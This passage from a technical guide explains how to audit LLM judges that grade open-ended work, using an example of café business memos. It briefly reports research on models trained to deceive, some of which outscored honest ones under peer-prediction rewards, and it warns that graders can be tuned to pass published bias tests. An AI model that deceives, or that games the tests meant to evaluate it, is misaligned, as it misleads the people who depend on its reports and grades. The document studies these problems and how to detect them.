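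Kohli measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. On three other datasets, the equivalent number was between 2.0 and 2.5.

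Unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Using models from different companies didn't make the judges independent, since the highest correlation (0.60) was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456.

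Many of these questions are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8. This comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as an error.

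More accurate graders can still make the same mistakes as one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

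Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same in recent frontier models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better answer in 91–93% of 400 comparisons from RewardBench. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4, independent graders. On a larger sample, the errors of ten graders built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent graders.

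That isn't a good reason to choose the ten small judges. Their majority vote was right on 60% of the 400 comparisons, counting ties as wrong, while the three frontier models' majority was right on 93%. The effective number describes how much a panel adds to one of its own members, so it can't be used to compare panels whose members differ in accuracy.

A panel's effective number matters most in tests of statistical significance. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of answers, treating the result as 1,000 independent votes makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The safer test combines the ten votes on each pair and counts 100 observations. Hossain and colleagues ran both tests on thousands of samples of this size. In 28% of the samples from RewardBench's Focus subset, only the test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference. The figure was 22% for factual questions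 and at most 2% for mathematics.

These percentages show how often the test's result was more certain than the votes justified. They don't show how often a conclusion was false, because one side of each pair really was better according to the answer key. They also depend on how close the contest was, since both tests will give the same result when one side wins easily. For the café, five judges scoring 200 memos provide 200 observations, not 1,000.

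The mean correlation can also hide a problem in part of the panel. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues kept the votes the same but reversed the answer key for pairs of answers where the judges most affected by position had voted against it. This made the majority wrong on almost every reversed pair. Yet when they reversed 20% of the key, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An auditor should look at the correlation for each pair of judges as well as the average.

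Asking one judge several times is easier than finding more judges, but adds less information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges vote repeatedly with random sampling. On difficult comparisons, the correlation between the errors of repeated votes was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models, so five votes were worth at most 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax models it was 0.66–0.71, so five votes were worth about 1.3 to 1.4. The predicted accuracy of a majority vote was off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when calculated as if the errors were independent, and by 0.8 when calculated with the correlation included.

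The headline example is less convincing. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Voting helps only a judge that is better than chance, and this one was wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

### Measuring shared errors with planted defects

Every correlation in the last section came from comparing verdicts with an answer key, which essays and business memos don't have. Using one person's rating in place of the key makes graders look too similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating, treated the difference as the model's error, and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of models from different companies.

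If the human rating is wrong, though, that mistake goes into every model's remainder:

(model 1's error − human's error) and (model 2's error − human's error)

If the two models and the person all make independent errors of the same size, the two remainders will still have a correlation of 0.5, because half of the variance in each comes from the person's errors. So the person's errors probably account for some of the 0.65 correlation.

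Planted defects avoid this problem because the auditor knows where they are. Suppose five café judges each grade 100 memos with a planted defect, and people who know the trade have confirmed that each defect should lower the score. Judges 1 and 2 each miss 50 of them. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 25, but in fact both miss 35. The correlation is

(share both miss − product of their miss rates) ÷ √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

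where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates. This gives (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = 0.4. The auditor repeats the calculation for all ten pairs of judges and takes the average. If that is also 0.4, the panel is worth

5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 1.9 graders

With 100 defects, the margin of error for one pair is nearly 0.2. Averaging over the ten pairs reduces it, but not as much as averaging ten independent estimates would, because all the pairs use the same memos. If the true mean correlation were between 0.3 and 0.5, the panel would be equivalent to 2.3 independent graders at the low end of that range and 1.7 at the high end.

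The auditor should do this separately for each type of defect. Judges on a panel may make independent errors when checking sums but overlook the same omissions, as the systems in Litvak's test did. If every judge misses a type of defect every time, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, even though this is the worst possible shared blind spot. The auditor therefore needs to report the miss rates too.

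The same calculation works for false alarms on harmless edits, but not for a bias that affects every memo equally. If all five judges add one undeserved point to every memo, their errors don't vary from memo to memo, so no correlation can be calculated.

Judges' misses on planted defects are also weak evidence about their errors of taste. Five judges who count as 1.9 independent judges on contradictions and bad sums could count as barely more than one on originality.

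### Rewarding graders for predicting one another

*Peer prediction* rewards graders in a way that makes honest reporting their best strategy. Each grader's reward depends on how well its report predicts another grader's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for reviews and ratings that nobody can check.

Suppose half of all café memos are sound, and a careful reader can tell which ones 80% of the time. A reader who thinks a memo is sound should expect a second careful reader to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The auditor therefore turns each verdict into a prediction that the second reader has a 68% chance of giving the same verdict, and pays

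1 − (1 − probability assigned to the second reader's actual verdict)²

An honest reader earns 0.90 points if the second reader agrees and 0.54 if not, for an average of 0.78. A reader who reports the opposite of what they think earns 0.65 on average, so honesty earns more points. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the memo is sound to score either reader.

In the general theorem, as *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) states it, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium when each grader's impression carries information about the others' impressions and the mechanism has the right prior probabilities. "Equilibrium" means that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a scheme for eliciting honest grades that failed the first condition because it scored each grader against a quantity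 independent of what the grader had seen, so honesty did not improve a grader's score.

*Theorist Toolbox* also points out that other equilibria can give graders at least as high a payoff as the honest one. In the café example, two readers who rate every memo "sound" without opening it always match, and each gets 0.90 instead of 0.78.

Later schemes remove the reward for constant answers. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split the work into two batches and count how often two judges give each combination of verdicts. In each batch they calculate the determinant of the table:

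(both say "sound" × both say "unsound") − (only judge 1 says "sound" × only judge 2 says "sound")

The payment is the product of the two batches' determinants. In a batch of 100 memos, two careful judges would typically both say "sound" 34 times, both say "unsound" 34 times, and disagree 16 times in each direction, giving a determinant of 34 × 34 − 16 × 16 = 900. If either judge calls every memo sound, the determinant is zero. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that with at least two judges, at least four tasks and some mild assumptions, reporting truthfully maximises a judge's expected payment whatever the other judges do.

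Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend the idea to free text. A separate "expert" model estimates how likely one AI model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's reward is

log Pr(first answer, given the second) − log Pr(first answer)

If everybody shares the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. Under a second theorem, which doesn't assume a shared prior, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population, and their beliefs differ by a limited amount. Developers can use the payments as a training reward. In one experiment, training with this reward restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost when researchers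 trained it to deceive, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters.

None of this protects against a shared bias. Suppose two café judges call a memo sound whenever it exceeds 500 words, and 50 of the 100 memos in a batch do. The judges agree on every memo, 50 sound and 50 unsound, so the determinant is 2,500, nearly three times what careful reading earns. If length has nothing to do with quality, pairing one of these judges with a careful reader gives 25 memos in each cell and a determinant of zero. On a panel of four judges who go by length and one careful reader, the careful reader would earn the least.

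This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they define honesty as reporting what the judge thinks. A judge that thinks long memos are better is honest when it says so. The theorems also assume that a judge's report depends only on its own assessment of the work, not on an easier cue that all the judges can use. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that uninformative equilibria are unavoidable whenever graders can coordinate on such cues. For an LLM judge, these cues include length, formatting and a familiar style.

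The experiments by Qiu and colleagues show a related failure. When one of the four models was deceptive, the honest models scored higher. With Mistral 7B as the expert, the deceptive models scored higher when two or three were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

Peer prediction also worked less well in subjects closer to open-ended work. The scores correlated with accuracy at 0.66 across science and mathematics topics, compared with 0.33 across other topics and 0.02 in the humanities. Qiu and colleagues suspect that people and models share fewer background assumptions outside the sciences, which would weaken the conditions their theorems need.

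Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator grades some of the work. Each grader's reward depends on agreement with the evaluator for work the evaluator has checked, and is fixed for the rest. They prove that this gives stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction schemes while needing fewer trusted evaluations. The evaluator can make random errors but must be unbiased, so an experienced café owner would be suitable only if they don't also favour long memos. Memos with planted defects can serve as extra checks.

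## Combining the tests into one audit

Each technique has a blind spot that another one covers, so an audit needs several of them. The table compares them for the café.

| Technique | What it assumes | What it finds | What it misses | Typical false alarm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | The set-up matches the real grading | Noise | Any consistent bias | Two equally good memos, where either verdict is fair | Very low: 150 runs |
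| Reword the request, reorder the rubric or swap two memos | Every version asks the same question | Effects of wording, order and position | Biases about the memo's content or style | A rewording that changes the standard | Low: 2–4 runs per memo |
| Change one feature | The edit leaves quality alone | Bias about length, layout or tone | Features that nobody varied | An edit that improved or damaged the memo | Medium: about 200 pairs, plus readers to check them |
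| Swap the author label | The author should not count | Bias for or against a name | A liking for the judge's own phrasing | A label that carries relevant information | Low: 3 versions per memo |
| Plant defects | Planted flaws resemble natural ones | Flaws the judge overlooks, and in whose work | Dullness, weak judgment, lack of originality | A change that deserved no penalty | High: people must confirm each defect |
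| Compare graders | The graders make different mistakes | Differences between graders | Biases they share | A difference in taste | Low for models, high for people |

A liking for safe, conventional advice could escape all six techniques if every judge on the panel shared it.

### An order of work

Cheap tests that can disqualify a grader should come first.

1. Write down the standard, the features it excludes and the smallest bias that would change the decision. If the owner can't say whether a feature counts, leave it out of the audit.
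2. Read the raw scores. If any are missing, off the scale or suspiciously constant, stop and repair the set-up.
3. Plant 20 blatant defects in sound memos. If the judge misses more than two or three, replace it.
4. Grade 30 memos five times each to measure the noise. If the later tests would then need more runs than the budget allows, stop and have people do the grading.
5. Reword the request, reorder the rubric and swap any pairs. If the verdicts change more than they do on plain repeats, average over several versions from here on.
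6. Vary the excluded features and the author label, one at a time. Stop at a number of memos fixed in advance, because an auditor who keeps adding memos until a result becomes significant will find biases that don't exist.
7. Plant subtler defects in each assistant's memos, along with harmless edits. If the judge catches clearly fewer in one assistant's work, don't rank the assistants until experts have graded some of it.
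8. Have other graders score the same memos. If every grader and every reasonable correction leads to the same decision, stop. Otherwise, buy expert grades.

An AI system such as SANE can draft the edits, although about four in ten of its tests were invalid. Hassell and colleagues point out that another tool, the Judge Reliability Harness, mainly changes the work being graded, while their own workbench can also change the judge's prompt and rubric.

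The auditor should test the audit too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where any difference is a false alarm, and also runs a comparison with a known difference, which its method should detect. The café auditor can do the same with two sets of untouched memos and one set with blatant defects.

### How many memos and how many tests

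Suppose the smallest length bias that matters is 0.2 points, and the differences between padded and original scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. For an 80% chance of detecting that bias at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs

number of pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ shift)² = 7.84 × 25 = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a fuller formula that allows for several runs per item.

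The 196 pairs should come from 196 different memos. Padding 49 memos in four ways produces the same number of pairs but less information, since the four versions of a memo share its peculiarities. An auditor who does this should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole memos, not single versions.

Testing many features makes false alarms more likely. If a grader has none of twelve suspected biases and the tests are independent, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no bias) must be below 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real biases. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first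 one that is too large.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) applied Holm's method to 20 tests of whether various corrections improve LLM judges. Five tests had p-values below 0.05. The smallest three (two below 0.0001 and one of 0.0009) pass, but the fourth, 0.0039, exceeds its threshold of 0.05/17, or 0.0029. The paper reports three survivors in some places and two in others, and three is correct. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

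Correcting for multiple tests requires a larger sample. At a significance limit of 0.0042, detecting the 0.2-point shift takes about 344 pairs instead of 196. The auditor can avoid this by naming one main bias to test before the audit begins, such as length bias, and treating any other bias found as tentative until it is confirmed on new memos.

Clearing a grader requires an equivalence test for each bias. If the auditor clears the grader only when it passes all twelve tests, the auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. But if a perfectly fair grader has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it will pass all twelve only 7% of the time. To clear fair graders more often, the auditor needs larger samples or a shorter list of biases.

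### Screening judges for a dental hygiene coach

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues describe a complete procedure and a trial of most of it. They were building an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. They had to choose between two small models for the coach, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and find a judge that could run on local hardware. They trained each model on three amounts of data and had all six versions respond to 200 scenarios, for 1,200 responses. Three local judges and two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each response on seven qualities, including correctness, relevance and safety.

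The procedure has six stages, each with a decision rule:

1. Decide what to measure. Keep a quality only if a rubric can define it, and leave checks with known answers to computer code.
2. Inspect the raw scores. Repair, rerun or flag any that are missing, off the scale, duplicated or constant.
3. Compare the local judges with the commercial ones. A local judge passes on a quality if its rank correlation with the commercial judges is not distinguishable from their correlation with each other. It goes forward if it passes on at least four of the seven qualities.
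4. Look for favouritism. Flag a judge only if it favours its own model family, or coaches trained on its family's data, clearly more than a control judge does.
5. Check whether the choice of coach depends on the judge. Accept a difference only if all the remaining local judges and at least one commercial judge clearly find it, and no judge clearly finds the opposite.
6. Have experts grade the work without seeing the judges' scores. Keep a judge if its agreement with the experts is not distinguishable from their agreement with one another.

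The second stage revealed a problem that the average scores had hidden. The Qwen coach had hit its length limit on 35 responses, and nearly all of these ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. These accidental defects tested the judges in the same way as planted ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, four judges scored the broken responses 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than the other responses, but Granite-4.2-30B gave the broken ones 0.98 and the others 0.99. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the broken responses slightly higher than the others for completeness.

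Two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, passed the third stage on six of the seven qualities, while Granite-4.2-30B passed on one. This rule is lenient because "not distinguishable" can mean only that the sample is small. Gemma's correlation with the commercial judges on relevance was 0.16 below the baseline of 0.56, but it passed because the margin of error for the difference just included zero. DeShong and colleagues say that such a pass is not evidence of equivalence. They chose the four-of-seven cutoff after seeing the results, although any cutoff from two to six would have kept the same judges.

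No judge met the criterion for favouritism. But GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 39% of the fully trained Qwen coach's responses and 21.5% of the Granite coach's. In 39 cases, it was the only one of the five judges to flag the response. It may have flagged claims that weren't invented, or it may have caught errors that the others missed. A majority vote can't show which, because the other four judges could all miss the same errors.

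The choice of coach also remained open because no quality met the fifth rule. The Granite coach led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, or 26 without the broken responses, but the five judges scored the same responses, so the 35 results are not independent. DeShong and colleagues chose Granite for expert review because of that lead and because it had never hit the length limit.

The sixth stage is still only a plan. No expert has graded the responses, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data and reference answers without expert review. The results therefore can't show whether any judge is right or which coach gives better advice. The procedure also has no repeats, controlled edits or planted defects, so a local judge that rewards length could pass the first five stages if the commercial judges reward it too.

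### The result for the café

In the café audit, assistant A's memos scored 0.6 points higher than assistant B's. Suppose the padding test shows that 400 extra words raise a memo's score by 0.4 on average, and that readers who know the trade find the padded and original versions equally useful. A's memos are 400 words longer than B's. The owner's standard gives no credit for length, so 0.4 of the 0.6 is bias, and the other 0.2 may be quality. If the standard did give credit for length, the 0.4 would not count as bias.

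The remaining difference of 0.2 may also be due to chance. The original gap had a standard error of 0.21, and the length effect, measured on 196 pairs, has a standard error of 1/√196, or 0.07. The standard error of the remaining difference is therefore √(0.21² + 0.07²), or about 0.22, which gives a 95% range from −0.24 to 0.64. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 would take about 880 memos from each assistant. Giving both assistants the same briefs and comparing their memos brief by brief would usually reduce that number.

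The judge missed more of the planted defects in A's memos than in B's, which by the earlier estimate gave A an undeserved 0.3 points. Adding this to the 0.4 would suggest that bias gave A 0.7 points in total, more than the 0.6-point gap, and that B's advice is better by 0.1.

That sum may count the same points twice. The memos in the padding test also had natural flaws. If padding hides a flaw, the judge deducts less for it, and the padding test already counts the higher score as an effect of length. If length is the only reason the judge misses more of A's flaws, the total is still 0.4, with 0.3 coming from hidden flaws and only 0.1 from a preference for long memos.

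To find out, the auditor can plant defects in B's memos, pad those memos to A's length and grade them again. If the catch rate falls from 75% to the 60% found in A's memos, length explains the whole difference in missed flaws, and A keeps its lead of 0.2 points. If the rate stays at 75%, the judge is missing flaws in A's memos for some other reason, perhaps the memos' confident tone. The two effects then add up, and B leads by 0.1 points. Until the auditor runs this test, they can report only a range, from a 0.1-point lead for B to a 0.2-point lead for A, before allowing for chance.

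### Correcting the scores

The auditor could subtract 0.1 points per hundred words from every score, but this works only if the 0.1 comes from a controlled test. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), existing length corrections for reward models often reduced accuracy when the longer answer was better.

Correcting a bias can also make a grader less accurate on other questions. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) gave some training examples more weight to make a reward model less sensitive to style. The model's accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where style pointed to the wrong answer, but fell on a set of safety questions.

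Running each comparison in both orders and calling split verdicts ties can make a grader less accurate. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench by 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, it lowered the accuracy of three other judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties. A prompt that combined both orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its bias toward formatted text also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 is neutral. After any correction, the auditor should repeat the tests that the grader had already passed.

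### Reporting bounds

If no correction is trustworthy, the auditor can report how much the bias could change the result. For the café, that could be the range from B leading by 0.1 to A leading by 0.2.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a formal guarantee that needs no human labels. Their method alters items in ways that shouldn't count, such as formatting, and measures the typical change in the judge's scores, Δ. It then pulls all the scores toward a central value, which makes Δ smaller, and adds random noise. The guarantee is

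Pr(the scores change by more than τ after such an alteration) ≤ δ

and it requires τ to be greater than Δ × √(2/δ).

Suppose altering one café memo typically moves its score by 0.4, and the auditor wants a tolerance τ of 0.5 with a failure rate δ of 1%. The shrunken Δ must then be below 0.5 ÷ 14.1, or about 0.035, so the method has to compress the scores to less than 9% of their original spread. Scores that could range from 1 to 10 now span about 0.8 points. The gap between the assistants shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.05, and length still accounts for two-thirds of it.

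Compression makes every difference smaller, including the bias, but it doesn't change which memo ranks first. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the noise, so the guarantee holds even if none is added. On Arena-Hard Auto, the new rankings correlated 61–99% with the judges' original ones. That shows how much of the original ranking survived, but that ranking may have been biased. The paper mostly gives the tolerance for these results as 0.5, but in one place as 0.05.

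The guarantee covers only the batch of work tested and biases no larger than the ones measured. It can give an owner reason not to read much into a small gap, but it can't show which assistant is better.

### Replacing the grader or paying for expert grades

The auditor should replace a judge that can't tell flawed memos from sound ones, because no adjustment can recover information that its scores don't contain. The auditor should choose the new judge by how well it estimates the quantity the owner will use. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings by people with experience in the relevant occupation. These workers rated 61.1% of AI responses acceptable, meaning 7 or more out of 9, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Choosing a judge by how well it ordered pairs of responses led to an average error of 10.5 percentage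 points in the acceptable share, compared with 5.8 points when choosing it by its error on that share. An owner who reads only memos that score 7 or more should use the second method.

A sample of expert grades can correct even biases that nobody has identified. Experts grade a random selection of each assistant's memos, and the auditor calculates

corrected gap = judge's gap + (average of expert − judge for A) − (average of expert − judge for B)

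If the experts score A's memos 0.5 points lower than the judge does and B's 0.1 lower, the corrected gap is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.2. With 50 memos from each assistant and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the differences, the correction alone has a standard error of 0.24. That sample would be enough to detect a large bias but not to determine whether A's remaining lead is real.

The judge's scores reduce the need for expert grades only to a limited extent. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half, and the savings in its experiments were even smaller. Lyu and Thompson found almost no savings. Human labels removed the judges' average bias, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, which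 limits the reduction in the margin of error to about 4%. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variation is probably disagreement between workers.

The experts need to grade both assistants' memos. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction

true share of good memos = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

where *p* is the share of memos that the judge passes, *q*₁ the share of good memos it passes and *q*₀ the share of bad ones it fails. Suppose half of each assistant's memos are good. The judge passes 90% of the good ones from either assistant, but fails 80% of B's bad memos and only 60% of A's. It therefore passes 55% of B's memos and 65% of A's. If the experts have graded only B's, the auditor will use B's rates for both assistants and get 50% for B and 64% for A. The correction has widened a false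 gap from 10 points to 14.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real data. On biology questions, the judges marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Using one set of rates for both models produced a confidently negative estimate of the difference, though the true difference was positive.

### Graders tuned to pass known tests

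Developers can also train a grader against a list of known biases. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists robustness to common biases among the reasons developers often prefer specially trained judges. But the training may not carry over to biases outside the list.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a critic model trained to spot four biases (position, length, majority opinion and positive tone). The critic reviewed three judges' verdicts on three new biases (fabricated citations, confident phrasing and formatting). Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points in five of the nine pairings of judge and bias, but gains of 2.4 to 10.8 points on fabricated citations outweighed these falls on average. The results for position are more worrying, because the critic had been trained on that bias. After its review, all three judges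 were less consistent when the answers swapped places, and Gemma 4 26B's consistency fell from 84% to 60%.

Prompting worked better, improving results in 20 of 21 combinations when judges reviewed their own verdicts for a named bias. Warning Claude Opus 4.6 about false signs of authority before it judged raised its accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%. However, the test put fabricated citations only on wrong answers, so a judge that marked down every answer with a citation would also have scored well. The same warning could make a judge mark down a café memo for citing a real survey of local rents. Yin and colleagues tested the three new biases on factual questions and leave open whether the results extend to creative writing.

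An auditor should keep some tests secret until the developer has finished tuning the grader. If the grader passes the published tests but fails the secret ones, the tuning has probably fitted it to the published tests without making it fairer.

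## Which findings from checkable tasks carry over to writing

Much of the evidence about LLM judges comes from mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests, where researchers can count a judge's mistakes. Anyone auditing a grader of essays or short stories has to decide how much of that evidence still applies.

Suppose an experiment on factual questions finds that a judge prefers answers with fake citations, that this preference lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points, and that a new instruction recovers most of the loss. Some of these findings may hold for writing while others don't. The bias carries over if the judge still prefers text with fake citations. Its size carries over only if the citations also influence the judge as much, relative to the rest of the text, as they did in the experiment. The remedy carries over only if whatever made it work is still available. If the instruction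 told the judge to compare each answer with a correct one, it can't help with an essay that has no correct version.

### Surface cues and problem-solving

Some biases depend only on cues that a judge can notice without understanding the work, such as an author's name, a bulleted layout or the order of two answers. Moving from mathematics to fiction doesn't remove these cues, so the biases should also exist in writing, though their size may differ.

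Other biases arise because the judge can't solve the problem, as when it accepts a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake. A story has no solution to get wrong, so such a bias may shrink, disappear or reverse when the judge grades stories. In Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, a model that strongly favoured its own inferior answers to general instructions showed no such preference on maths problems.

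A simple model suggests how the size of a cue's effect might change. Suppose a judge combines its own impression of a work with an expectation based on the label:

score = *w* × impression + (1 − *w*) × expectation

If the judge expects human work to be 1 point better than AI work, swapping the labels moves the score by (1 − *w*) points. A sensible judge would rely on its impression to the extent that the impression is accurate:

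*w* = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of the impression's errors)

Suppose that, for answers to sums, the errors have a ninth of the variance of quality. Then *w* is 0.9 and the label moves the score by 0.1. If the errors for stories have the same variance as quality, *w* is 0.5 and the label moves the score by 0.5, five times as much, although the judge's expectation is the same.

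Nobody has shown that LLM judges weigh evidence in this way, but researchers can test the model's prediction that labels will matter more in fiction unless they create weaker expectations there. Dates are a likely exception, because a 1950 explanation of genetics predates the discovery of DNA's structure, so its age is real evidence against it, while a 1950 story may be as good as a new one.

### Labels on explanations and stories

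Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, compared how labels affect judgments of two kinds of writing. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Two judges chose the better text in each pair. The researchers gave each text in a pair a different label, then swapped the labels without moving the texts.

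GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when the first was labeled "new (2025)" and the second "old (1950)". With the labels swapped, it chose the first in 42%, a shift of 30 points toward the newer label. The table gives the shifts toward the label named first.

| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
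| Human or unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human or AI | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| AI or unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| New or old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Each label shifted verdicts in the same direction for both kinds of writing. The preference for human over AI authors was several times larger for stories, and the preference for recent work was smaller, as the model predicts.

The samples were small, and chance could explain the rise from 7 to 14 even if every changed verdict had gone in the same direction, which would minimise the noise. On the same assumption, chance is a poor explanation for the larger preference for human over AI stories or for the weaker effect of dates. ELI5 isn't a strictly checkable task, because its explanations differ in clarity as well as accuracy, so the comparison is between factual writing and fiction.

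*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six mostly older judges, added labels for the author's age, education, gender and ethnicity. Averaged over all labels and judges, the shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for explanations. The researchers report a larger shift for stories with nearly every type of label, including dates. But their figures show that dates had a smaller effect on stories than on explanations in five of the six judges. For Llama 3.3 70B, the effect was 14 points for stories and 37 for explanations. Gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect. Their shifts ran in both directions and reached 8 points, so a shift of 5 or 7 points is weak evidence of bias.

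The judges never mentioned the labels when explaining their choices in the first study. In the follow-up, they mentioned them in an average of 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories. Qwen3 235B referred to the author's education in 76% of its explanations for factual answers but only 13% for stories, even though swapping the labels "educated" and "uneducated" shifted its choices on stories by 74 points. An auditor who looks for bias by reading a judge's explanations may therefore find it in factual work and miss it in fiction.

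The first study's data also contain a possible position bias that the paper doesn't discuss. Averaged over all the labels, both judges chose the first explanation about half the time but the first story about 70% of the time. If the stories were in random order, this is a large bias that barely appeared in factual writing. The better stories may instead have happened to come first. Swapping the stories as well as the labels would have shown which explanation was right.

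### Essays scored from 1 to 6

Effect sizes are hard to compare across tasks when the scoring scale also changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that Ludwick and Hsiao used as their fixed library of tests, and reports a trial with four judges. The tests included changes of layout, paraphrases, longer versions and identical repeats. The judges' average rates of matching the expected score ranged from 37% to 53% on student essays, and from 60% to 79% on two sets of safety questions, such as whether a response is harmful.

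The judges seem much steadier on safety, but the essays had six possible scores and the safety questions had two. Dev and colleagues themselves suggest that the scale explains the gap. A judge that guessed at random would match the expected essay score one time in six, and the expected safety verdict half the time. The formula for Cohen's kappa can remove this advantage, on the rough assumption that all scores are equally likely. The average match rate for essays was 48%, so

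(0.48 − 0.17) ÷ (1 − 0.17) = 0.37

The same calculation gives 0.30 and 0.41 for the two sets of safety questions, so most of the apparent difference between them and the essays disappears.

The edits can't explain most of the failures on essays, because the judges matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time on unedited essays, compared with 60% on paraphrased ones. Each set contained only ten items, so a single essay could change a judge's result on one test by 10 percentage points. The trial shows that exact scores on a six-point scale are unreliable, but it can't show whether judges are more biased when grading essays than when grading safety.

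The trial is also a poor guide to which judge to use for essays. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results varied most from test to test on the essays and least on one of the safety sets, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's did the opposite. Judges' flip rates similarly moved in different directions between Norman and colleagues' benchmarks.

### Grading without a reference answer

A *reference answer* is a correct or model answer that the judge sees while grading. It matters most for biases that depend on problem-solving, because a judge that can't solve the problem can still compare an answer with the solution.

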